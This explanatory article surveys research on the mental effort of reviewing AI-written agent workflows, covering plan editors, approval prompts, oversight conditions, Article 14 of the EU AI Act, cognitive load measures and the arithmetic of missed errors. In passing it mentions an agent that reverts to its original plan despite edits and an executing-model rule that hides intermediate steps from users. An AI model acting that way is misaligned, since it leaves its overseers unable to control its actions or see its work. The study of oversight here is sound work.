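# Cognitive Load in Human Review of AI-Generated Workflows

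## Workflows that language models write and people approve

A workflow is a set of steps for a language model system to carry out, including their order, branches and loops. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write workflows as well as follow them. A person types a short request, the model breaks it into steps, and the person reads, corrects and approves the steps before the system carries them out. In many current products the system is an agent, which means it carries out steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it may make a purchase, delete a file or change a company's software.

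The reviewer is the person who reads, checks, edits or approves a workflow. Companies and lawmakers rely on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, which takes effort. Psychologists use the term cognitive load for the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. When a workflow demands more than the reviewer can give, either the review is delayed or the reviewer approves the workflow without really checking it.

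### Low-code LLM

*Low-code LLM* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft Research Asia, proposed that people steer a language model by editing a flowchart instead of rewording a prompt. The name comes from low-code programming, in which people build software largely by clicking and dragging, as in Scratch or Visual Basic. At the time, getting ChatGPT to handle a long task meant writing a careful prompt, reading the output and trying again, without seeing how the model had got from one to the other. A workflow that both the person and the model could read was meant to make that process visible.

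The system gives two roles to GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. The first is the planning model, which receives the user's task and must return a standard operating procedure in a fixed format, without solving the task. Each step has a name, a description and any jumps it needs. A jump consists of a condition and the number of the step to perform if it holds. Otherwise, the steps run in order. A jump forward creates a branch, and a jump back creates a loop. In the paper's sample workflow, for an essay on drunk driving, the steps are research, outline, write and proofread, and the outline step has a jump back to research if the material runs short.

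A workflow in this format for refund requests at an online shop might look like this:

| Step | Name | Description | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the order | Ask the customer for the order number and look it up | If no order matches, jump to step 1 |
| 2 | Check the date | Compare the delivery date with the 30-day return period | If more than 30 days have passed, jump to step 4 |
| 3 | Refund | Return the purchase price to the customer's card | |
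| 4 | Reply | Write to the customer with the outcome | |

Suppose the shop's manager reads it and knows that the shop refunds goods that arrive broken, whatever the date. With a click and a few words, the manager adds a second jump to step 2, which leads to step 3 if the item arrived broken. But a customer whose lamp arrived broken 40 days ago now meets both conditions in step 2, and they lead to different steps. Cai and colleagues' instructions for carrying out a workflow contain no rule for that case, so the manager should reword the older condition too. The manager also may or may not notice that step 1 never ends for a customer who has lost the order number.

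Low-code LLM lets users edit a workflow in six ways. They can add or remove steps, add or remove jumps, rewrite a step's name or description, drag steps into a different order, have the planning model generate the workflow again, or extend a step into a smaller workflow. In the essay example, extending "write" produces separate steps for the introduction, the body and the conclusion. Users can keep extending steps until they have the detail they want, and each extension gives them more text to check.

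Once the user confirms the flowchart, the system turns it back into text and passes it to the executing model, which must follow it strictly. The model's instructions also forbid it to show the person it is talking to the steps it is following or any intermediate results, on the grounds that these would be confusing. This rule suits one of the paper's examples, a hotel assistant that talks to guests and follows a workflow edited by the manager. It suits the essay writer less well, because the writer approves the steps but then receives only the essay, with no account of how the steps went.

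Cai and colleagues tried the system on four pilot cases: an essay, an object-oriented program, the hotel assistant and a helper for writing résumés. For each, they show a workflow, a user's edits and the output. In the programming case, ChatGPT designed the program's objects poorly from a prompt alone but produced correct code when it followed a human-edited workflow. These cases are demonstrations, and the paper does not measure cognitive load, so it is unclear whether editing the flowchart was less work than rewriting the prompt.

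Cai and colleagues name three limitations. Users carry a greater cognitive load because they have to understand and modify the workflows. A bad plan requires heavy editing. The design also assumes that users have the domain knowledge and skill to edit well. Cai and colleagues expected better models to solve the problem of bad plans, and models have since become much better planners. However, better planning does not give users the domain knowledge they lack, and it only partly reduces their cognitive load, since they still have to read a plan to find out whether it is good.

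They also observed workflows that were too sketchy or too detailed, and extensions that repeated or contradicted the original steps. They considered such cases very rare and recommended using the "Regenerate" button. Pressing it is easy, but the user then has to read a new workflow from the beginning. Later interfaces use other displays and editing tools to reduce this work.

### Plans, actions, traces and results

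In the essay case, a user of Low-code LLM has to judge the workflow before it runs and the text it produces. Working with an agent adds two more things to judge. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft in which a user can have to judge all four, with the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day.

The employee types the request and Magentic-UI displays a plan, which is a workflow shown to a person before it runs. The plan lists the steps in ordinary language. The employee puts in the correct booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot, and nothing runs until the employee accepts. Mozannar and colleagues argue that misunderstandings are quickest to correct in the plan, because execution can take minutes to hours. People can also add knowledge the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example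 of a user who asks for a laptop charger and knows that only the manufacturer's own site sells it.

Magentic-UI pauses before making the booking so that the employee can approve it. This is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one specific action before it runs. The action is much smaller than a plan, but it may be harder to undo.

As the agent works, it produces a trace, which is a record of its steps, tool calls, stated reasons, screenshots and summaries. Magentic-UI groups the agent's actions under the plan step they belong to and collapses them when that step is complete, to avoid crowding the screen. The agent finishes by giving the result, in this case a message that the shuttle is booked. The employee can check the result by going back through the trace or asking the agent follow-up questions.

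The plan, the payment, the trace and the result each require different knowledge and work from a reviewer. To judge the plan, the employee needs an idea of how such a booking should go. Judging the payment requires knowing what it is for and whether the company will refund it. The trace is difficult to review because it is long, and the employee has to find the one place where the agent chose the wrong day. The result is short, but a message that the shuttle is booked looks the same whether or not it is true. Verification cost, the time and effort needed to find out whether a plan, action or result is correct, can therefore be low for one of these and high for another within the same task.

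An agent's plan, actions and output each need review, because approving one does not validate the others. The agent may depart from a sound plan when a page fails to load, and an ordinary payment may be part of a mistaken plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that agents can produce right outputs for wrong reasons, so users need to look at how an agent worked as well as at what it delivered.

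Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents, and found four forms of work. Developers set up controls before giving the agent any task, plan with it, monitor its actions and growing trace as it runs, and review the finished trace and results afterwards. Earlier research had largely overlooked the first of these, which happens before there is anything to review. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all were regular users, so the interviews are better evidence of what such people do than of how common it is.

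According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, developers delegate review to other agents more than any other part of supervision. A person often looks at the work only after agents have reviewed it several times. Developers still do some of the supervision themselves, partly because delegating it has drawbacks and partly to keep understanding their projects.

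### Human-in-the-loop control and overreliance

Human-in-the-loop control means that a person must or may intervene before or while a system acts. In Magentic-UI, the "Accept" button is an example of required intervention, and the pause button is an example of optional intervention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who has to prevent unintended harm; in work on autonomous weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person who gives feedback from which the system learns. Someone using an agent today may be doing all three while also trying to get a job done, so a user who wants a shuttle booked is also supposed to be sceptical about the booking.

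Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. An agent produces intermediate steps and outputs faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and the information a reviewer would need is scattered across components that change or disappear. Warnings to "double-check" leave the work to the user and seldom come with the means to do it. Their position paper argues from other people's studies, but the point that an overseer's presence is not enough needs little evidence, since people often accept terms and conditions without reading them.

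Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is usually called overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a common definition that also includes delegating to a system when one ought not to. The paper distinguishes overreliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, even if they had the expertise to see the hole. The opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring correct output, is underreliance.

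The distinction between reliance and trust matters for workflow reviewers because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A tired reviewer may approve a plan without particularly trusting it. A reviewer who approves a sound plan without reading it does not meet the definition, because the output was not wrong, and the approval looks the same as a careful one. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which they know the system was wrong.

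### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what oversight needs beyond a person's presence. The group included computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose four conditions a person must meet to do so reliably. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

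- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
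- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues include the ability to keep one's attention on the task, and give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. An overseer of university admissions who uses the override to push down applicants of colour has the other three and is still not effective.

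A person reviewing a workflow can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A plan editor gives the reviewer causal power only if the agent follows the edited plan. If the agent reverts to its original plan halfway through, the editor is a pseudo-option. The shop manager in the refund example had causal power and good intentions but lacked epistemic access to the customer who met both of the workflow's conditions. Someone facing the sixtieth approval prompt of the afternoon may be able to understand it but no longer have the attention to read it. Cognitive load mainly affects epistemic access and self-control, which adding another button does not improve.

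Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, since a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and power. They suggest that training can support all four conditions, that exhaustion works against epistemic access and self-control, and that time pressure can remove even causal power when the chance to override lasts only a moment. They base these links on reasoning and acknowledge that some need considerable empirical research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the theory of work design, adopts the conditions and adds that satisfying, motivating work may make fitting intentions more likely.

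Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green finds that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies still legitimise faulty systems.

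Green supports the first claim with many experiments and field evidence. People defer to automated advice even when there is evidence against it, and training and explicit instructions to verify do not stop them from doing so. Police in London, using live facial recognition, judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When people do depart from an algorithm's advice, they often make things worse. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, have raised detention rates by overriding recommendations to release defendants. Green sees a mismatch in the job itself behind these problems. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the staff to check its predictions.

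The second claim concerns blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. Green argues that those who chose and supplied the system were more responsible than those who operated it. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, a reviewer who had no real chance of spotting a fault is not morally responsible for it, though their name may still be on the approval.

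Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify its use in writing, include evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit the justification to public review. Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic about human oversight. They cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has clearly defined it. Green's review also includes a favourable case, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its mistakes.

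It is uncertain how far Green's findings apply to workflows. Most of the evidence concerns a person looking at a single score or match, often with little other information. A plan in plain language gives the reviewer more to question, and users of Magentic-UI can correct a step instead of only accepting or rejecting the whole plan. But a plan is also far longer to read, and there is often no single right answer to compare it with. Green's findings are a reason to demand evidence that reviewers catch errors in workflows, but they cannot replace that evidence.

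### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most prominent legal requirement of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk, which might include an agent that screens job applicants but would not ordinarily include one that books a shuttle. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

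The people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
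- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Sterz and colleagues compared the list with their own conditions. Overriding and stopping correspond to causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpreting correspond to epistemic access. Little in the list corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They find the list uneven because it puts a concrete stop button next to a very general duty to enable understanding. They also think automation bias is an odd choice as the only psychological hazard, since exhaustion and other biases matter too. Awareness of automation bias may also do little to reduce it, if Green is right that the bias persists despite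 training and explicit instructions to verify.

Article 14 does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

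When Article 14 does apply, organisations will still have to work out how much one person can oversee, because it sets no limit on how many outputs a reviewer may have to judge in a day and no minimum time for judging each one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

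## The mental effort of reading, checking and editing

The refund workflow has only four steps, but to see what happens to the customer whose lamp arrived broken 40 days ago, the shop manager reviewing it must keep the delivery date, the return period and both jumps in mind at once. Cognitive load theory explains why this is hard and what could make it easier.

### Cognitive load theory

John Sweller and other educational psychologists developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to improve teaching. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* defines cognitive load as the total working memory resources that a learning task requires. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about, and it can hold only a little new information for a short time. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites two estimates of working memory capacity,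 about seven units and about four.

Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) explain in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* that the limits of working memory effectively disappear when the information comes from long-term memory. A fluent reader of English sees the word "characteristics" as one unit, while someone learning the alphabet has to work through 15 letters.

Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material and depends on how many elements a person has to consider together. A reviewer can understand step 3 of the refund workflow, which returns the purchase price to the customer's card, by itself. Step 2 has a higher intrinsic load because the reviewer also has to consider the steps it can jump to.

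Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented. If the workflow is in one window and the shop's returns policy is in another, the manager has to switch between the two and combine them mentally. Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026) call this split attention in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, which applies the theory to software. A better layout can remove extraneous load, but intrinsic load falls only if the workflow becomes simpler or the reviewer learns more. The two kinds add together, so a clear display matters most when the workflow is complicated. Older accounts add a third kind, germane load, but Sweller and colleagues now use that term for the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic load.

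Cognitive load is different from the time a task takes. Comparing 200 order numbers with a list takes a long time, but the reviewer needs to remember only one number at a time. The broken lamp problem may take only a minute but fill working memory.

Load is also different from fatigue. Sweller and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that sustained mental effort temporarily reduces working memory capacity, which would leave a tired reviewer with less capacity for the same load. Difficulty is closer to load, and people's ratings of difficulty and mental effort tend to correlate. But a task can be difficult because the reviewer lacks a fact, such as whether the shop refunds broken goods, and more working memory would not supply it.

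### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

Researchers often measure load by asking people about it. A common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, studied ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished questionnaire has six scales:

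- Mental demand: how much mental effort the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical effort it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt.
- Performance: how successful the person thinks they were.
- Effort: how hard the person worked.
- Frustration: how disappointed, bored or annoyed the person felt.

The overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings, so a high score for reviewing a workflow could come from a tight deadline or an annoying interface. The separate ratings are therefore often more informative than the total.

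The NASA-TLX questionnaire spread far beyond aviation. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed it. Darejeh and colleagues reviewed 87 software studies and found that NASA-TLX scores generally agreed with behavioural measures such as how long people took. However, people answer from memory after the task and may overestimate or underestimate their load.

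A low score may mean the person has stopped checking, which is a more serious problem for research on review. People rate the work they did, which may be much less than proper review requires. A manager who glances at the flowchart and approves it can truthfully report low mental demand and little effort. The manager may also report good performance, because nobody has pointed out the error they missed.

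In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight master's students for seven months as they used language models in internships, consulting and research jobs. The models sped up writing but gave the students much more to read, and the constant vigilance exhausted them. Some found evaluation less demanding in tasks outside their expertise, where they judged the output by cruder criteria. The group was small and came from one elite university, but its experience suggests that low reported load doesn't necessarily mean the review succeeded.

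Researchers can test whether an interface makes review easier by putting known errors into workflows, counting how many the reviewers catch, and asking them about their cognitive load. If load falls and reviewers catch just as many errors, the interface has probably helped, but if load falls and they catch fewer, they may be checking less.

### Understanding, judging and changing a workflow

A reviewer has to understand what a workflow will do, judge whether that is right, and change it where necessary without breaking other steps. In Low-code LLM, Cai and colleagues acknowledged the load of understanding and modifying workflows, but judging them also takes effort.

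To understand a workflow, a reader has to run it in their head. Reading the refund steps in order shows what happens to a customer with a recent order. For other customers, the manager has to follow the jumps and remember how the customer reached each step. Step 4, for example, is to write to the customer with the outcome, which is a refund if the customer came from step 3 and a refusal if they jumped from step 2.

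The manager has to judge the workflow against things that may not be on the screen, such as the returns policy, consumer law and how customers behave. Omissions are especially hard to find because nothing marks the place where a step should be. The refund workflow has no step to check whether the customer has already received a refund, and the manager could understand all four steps without noticing this.

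Judging may also require looking something up or running a test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that verification takes more than time. A check may require scarce expertise, access to realistic data, help from another team or permission to run a risky test. Trying the refund workflow on ten old orders might take five minutes, but only for someone who has access to the orders.

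Changing a workflow takes mental effort because the steps depend on one another. Suppose the manager wants customers to send a photo before any refund and adds this as a new step 3, so the refund becomes step 4 and the reply becomes step 5. Unless the software updates the jump in step 2, customers who miss the 30-day deadline will be sent to step 4 and receive a refund. The manager therefore has to understand and judge the connected steps again after the edit.

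Rewriting AI output can seem easier than checking and repairing it. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which programmers were reluctant to review and repair generated code in depth and preferred to rewrite it themselves. Rewriting spares them the work of understanding code they didn't write, but gives up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

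### Metacognitive demands

Reviewers also have to keep track of their own thinking. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thoughts and behaviour, and Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that generative AI requires a lot of it. They compare the user to a manager who delegates work to a team, and describe four abilities that such a person needs:

- Self-awareness: knowing one's goals, including those that usually remain unspoken. A shop manager may never have had to put into words that regular customers get an extra week.
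- Task decomposition: breaking a goal into smaller tasks.
- Well-adjusted confidence: knowing how far to trust one's own judgement.
- Metacognitive flexibility: noticing that an approach is failing and changing it.

These demands add to cognitive load, but load has other sources. For example, typing a request takes more effort than speaking it, even though it doesn't require much reflection.

A model that writes a workflow does much of the task decomposition, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it divided the task sensibly. That makes well-adjusted confidence more important. Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish between calibration, which is how well a person's overall confidence matches their overall accuracy, and resolution, which is how well their confidence separates correct judgements from mistaken ones. A reviewer who is 90% confident in each of 100 judgements and gets 90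 right is well calibrated. But their confidence doesn't help them decide which workflows to recheck, because they were just as confident about the ten mistakes.

Confidence can also depend on misleading cues, such as speed. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged answers to be more correct when the answers appeared faster. In another experiment, the longer a problem took, the less confidence people required before giving an answer, even when they could reply "I don't know". Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that fast, fluent output from a model could make people too confident in the output and in their own ability to evaluate it. Most of this evidence comes from experiments without generative AI, so the size of the effect on workflow review is uncertain.

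### When checking is worth the effort

A reviewer with limited attention also has to decide whether to check at all. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice in which people weigh costs against benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. Applied to a workflow, a simple version of this account is that a person gains by checking when:

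error probability × chance of detection × loss avoided > verification cost

Suppose that 5% of workflows contain a serious error, a check catches 60% of these errors, and catching one saves $200. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 per workflow. If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, a ten-minute check costs $10, which is more than it saves. A three-minute check costs $3, so it is worth doing if it still catches 60% of the errors. If it catches only 25%, it saves $2.50, which is less than it costs.

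Better models can make checking less worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 2% and an error would lose $200, a check that catches 60% of errors is worth $2.40, which is less than even the three-minute check costs. Skipping the check would then be sensible, if these estimates are right. If the workflow could cause a $20,000 loss, the same check would be worth $240. The reviewer and the organisation may also disagree about whether a check is worthwhile, because the reviewer spends the ten minutes while the organisation loses the money.

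Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong about one time in five. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path through the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

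When people saw only the suggestion, they overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path on the maze reduced overreliance in hard mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. The researchers had predicted an effect in medium mazes. They had also expected the effect in hard mazes to depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but found no support for that.

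Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than a highlighted path on medium and hard mazes, and seemed no better than no explanation. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, participants chose between a larger payment without an explanation and a smaller payment with one. They gave up more money for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

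These results support the idea that people check more when checking is easier or better rewarded, but they do not test the whole formula, because the AI's error rate stayed about the same. The account also does not easily explain the result for medium mazes. People valued the highlighted path more on medium mazes than on easy ones, yet in the earlier study it did not clearly reduce overreliance on either. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough, but without a separate measure of how hard a maze must be, that explanation could fit almost any result.

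Workflow review also differs from the maze tasks, which had one correct exit, low stakes, and explanations that always exposed the AI's errors. An agent's explanation of a refund workflow may be fluent but fail to reveal that a step is missing. Jarmak argues that an explanation helps only if the reviewer can use it to check something that was previously impossible or too laborious to check. A highlighted path meets that test, but a longer account of the agent's reasoning may only give the reviewer more to read.

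A broader objection to the cost-benefit account is that people can misjudge all three quantities on the left of the formula. They may underestimate the error probability because the workflow is well written or the last ten were fine. They may overestimate their chance of detection, as the research on confidence suggests. The loss is hard to estimate without understanding what a step will do. If the reviewer in the example believes 1% of workflows contain an error when the true figure is 5%, a check worth $6 seems worth $1.20, and the reviewer skips even the three-minute version.

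Vasconcelos and colleagues can accept much of this objection, since their account concerns the effort and benefits people perceive. It may therefore predict what reviewers do without showing that they choose well. Making checks easier should still help, but not when a reviewer is convinced there is nothing to find.

### Why expertise lowers the load

Reviewing the same workflow takes an expert less mental effort because the expert can draw on long-term memory. An experienced shop manager recognises steps 1 to 3 as an ordinary returns procedure, which takes up little working memory, and knows that such procedures usually have an exception for faulty goods. A new employee has to work out each condition separately and may not know that anything is missing. Sweller and colleagues therefore consider complexity measures largely useless if they ignore a person's knowledge. They also warn that guidance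 which helps beginners can add unnecessary load for experts, who have to read what they already know.

Expertise also changes how people work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce.

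| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per prompt | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | About 600 | About 3,200 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that users abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

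Verified success means that the user achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. The success and abandonment figures compare people doing similar work of similar value. Experts were better at rescuing a session that had gone wrong, which requires noticing the problem and knowing what to change. But they also set off more than twice as many actions with each prompt and received about five times as much text. Experts hand over larger pieces of work, so they may have more to check in total even if they find each step easier to check.

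Anthropic did not measure cognitive load or how carefully people read the output. Its measures of expertise and success also overlap, because what users asked Claude to verify counted towards their expertise rating and passing tests counted towards verified success. Someone who asks for tests may therefore score higher on both, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference in success comes from expertise itself.

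Success improved mostly between novice and intermediate users, and experts did little better than intermediates. Knowing the task also seemed to matter more than being a programmer. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. If the same is true of review, a working knowledge of refunds may be enough to review the shop's workflow well, though reviewers can lose that knowledge if they stop handling refunds themselves.

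## How the effort grows with the size and structure of a workflow

Adding a step to a workflow gives the reviewer one more thing to read and may also change what the other steps have to do. If the shop manager adds a step that offers customers store credit, the reply at the end has to mention the credit, and the manager has to decide whether a customer who accepts it can still ask for a refund. The effort a new step adds therefore depends largely on how many other steps it affects.

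### Element interactivity

In cognitive load theory, intrinsic load rises with element interactivity. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, define an element as anything a person has to process and learn. Elements interact when a person can understand them only by considering them together. Memorising the symbols of the periodic table is difficult because there are so many, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. An equation has far fewer symbols, but a student has to consider them together to understand it.

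Comparing 200 order numbers with a list has low element interactivity. Step 2 of the refund workflow has more because it contains jumps.

Chen and colleagues measure element interactivity by counting the interacting elements a person has to deal with. They estimate that a novice solving a/b = c for a has to deal with 28, including the symbols in each line and the operations that connect the lines, while someone who knows the method has to deal with only one. Writing down intermediate steps also helps, because people then have less to hold in mind. A flowchart partly helps a reviewer in the same way by showing where each jump leads, but it can't show a connection that the model left out.

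These counts are estimates, because nobody can measure exactly what a person already knows. Chen and colleagues consider them good enough only to distinguish tasks that differ greatly. Most of their examples come from mathematics and similar subjects. Element interactivity can therefore help explain why one workflow is harder to review than another, but it does not give a number of steps at which review fails.

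### Steps, pairs and paths

Counting a workflow's parts is easier than counting elements, but it ignores the reader's knowledge. A workflow with n steps has n descriptions to read and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps that might depend on each other. Each two-way branch can double the number of paths, so b independent branches give up to 2^b paths.

| | Smaller workflow | Larger workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 24 |
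| Two-way branches | 1 | 4 |
| Possible pairs of dependent steps | 28 | 276 |
| Possible paths | 2 | 16 |

Suppose the shop's refund workflow grows from 8 steps to 24 and now asks four yes-or-no questions: whether the item is faulty, whether the customer lives abroad, whether they paid with a gift card, and whether the item was on sale. The number of steps has tripled, but the number of pairs of steps has grown almost tenfold, and the number of paths has grown eightfold, from 2 to 16. One of those paths is for a customer who lives abroad and used a gift card to buy a discounted lamp that arrived broken, and the manager may never have thought about what that customer should receive.

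The figures for pairs and paths are upper bounds, and good structure keeps the actual numbers lower. If each step uses only the result of the step before it, 24 steps have 23 dependencies instead of 276. If each of the four questions can end the process with a refusal, there are only five paths. If the answers don't affect one another, the manager can check each question's two outcomes separately, with eight checks instead of 16. But the manager first has to find out whether this is true. If the shop pays return postage only for faulty items, and postage from abroad needs a different form, the manager has to consider those two questions together.

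The formula for paths leaves out loops. A loop with no limit makes the number of possible paths infinite, but a reviewer does not have to trace them all. The reviewer usually only needs to ask what changes on each pass and what ends the loop. Asking what ends the loop reveals the endless loop in step 1 of the original refund workflow.

Some of the errors that models make are in how steps relate to each other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowMind*, studied models that build workflows out of calls to software tools. They say that when a model builds the workflow while carrying out the task, typical errors are missing steps, steps in the wrong order and inconsistent inputs to the tools, especially in long tasks. A reviewer can't find a wrong order by looking at one step. Inconsistent inputs can be even harder to find, because the conflicting steps may be far apart.

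Liu and colleagues also tested whether the workflows worked. When GPT-4.1 planned first and then carried out the plan, 97% of its workflows had a valid structure, but only 24% of the test cases passed. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4.1, so the error rate is out of date. Even so, the gap shows that a well-formed workflow can give wrong answers, and a reviewer who checks only the structure would miss most of the failures.

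### How missed errors add up

A reviewer who is likely to catch any given error can still often miss at least one when a workflow contains several. If there are five errors and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the reviewer will catch four on average but has only about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of catching all five. To have an 80% chance of catching all five, the reviewer would need to catch each one about 96% of the time.

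Longer workflows have more places for errors. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of containing an error and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, which leaves a 1% chance of an error in each step after review. An eight-step workflow is then error-free after review about 92% of the time, and a 24-step workflow about 79% of the time. If errors are harder to see in the longer workflow and the reviewer catches only 60% of them, the figure for 24 steps falls to about 62%.

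Real errors are often not independent. A manager who doesn't know the law on faulty goods may miss every error that involves it, while a manager who finds one such error may look for the rest. In the extreme case, a reviewer catches all five errors 80% of the time and misses all five 20% of the time. The average number of missed errors is the same as before, but the reviewer is much more likely to catch all five and also much more likely to miss all five. If the errors were independent, a reviewer would miss all five only about once in 3,000 reviews.

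### Experiments on business process diagrams

The arithmetic shows only how much there could be to check. The closest evidence on how well people cope with it comes from experiments with business process diagrams, which companies use to document work such as handling invoices. Boxes stand for tasks, arrows show their order, and symbols called gateways mark where paths split or join. In a typical experiment, people answer questions about a diagram, such as whether one task can still happen after another.

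Hajo Reijers and Jan Mendling have done much of this research. Column 2's *BPM Milan* (2008), which covers one of their conference papers, reports the general finding that bigger diagrams contain more errors and are harder to understand. How densely the parts connect also matters, as does the education of the person who drew the diagram. However, big diagrams tend to describe complicated businesses, so their size may not cause these problems.

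People can struggle with large diagrams even while looking at them. In *The Influence of Using Collapsed Sub-processes and Groups*, Turetken, Dikici and colleagues (2019) tested 60 employees of a large company and 140 graduate students on two of the company's real processes, which had 122 and 133 boxes, gateways and other symbols. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about each process and got about 60% right on average. The students, who had almost finished a course on process management, worked faster than the employees but were less accurate. Turetken and colleagues suggest that the employees may have known the business better or taken the task more seriously.

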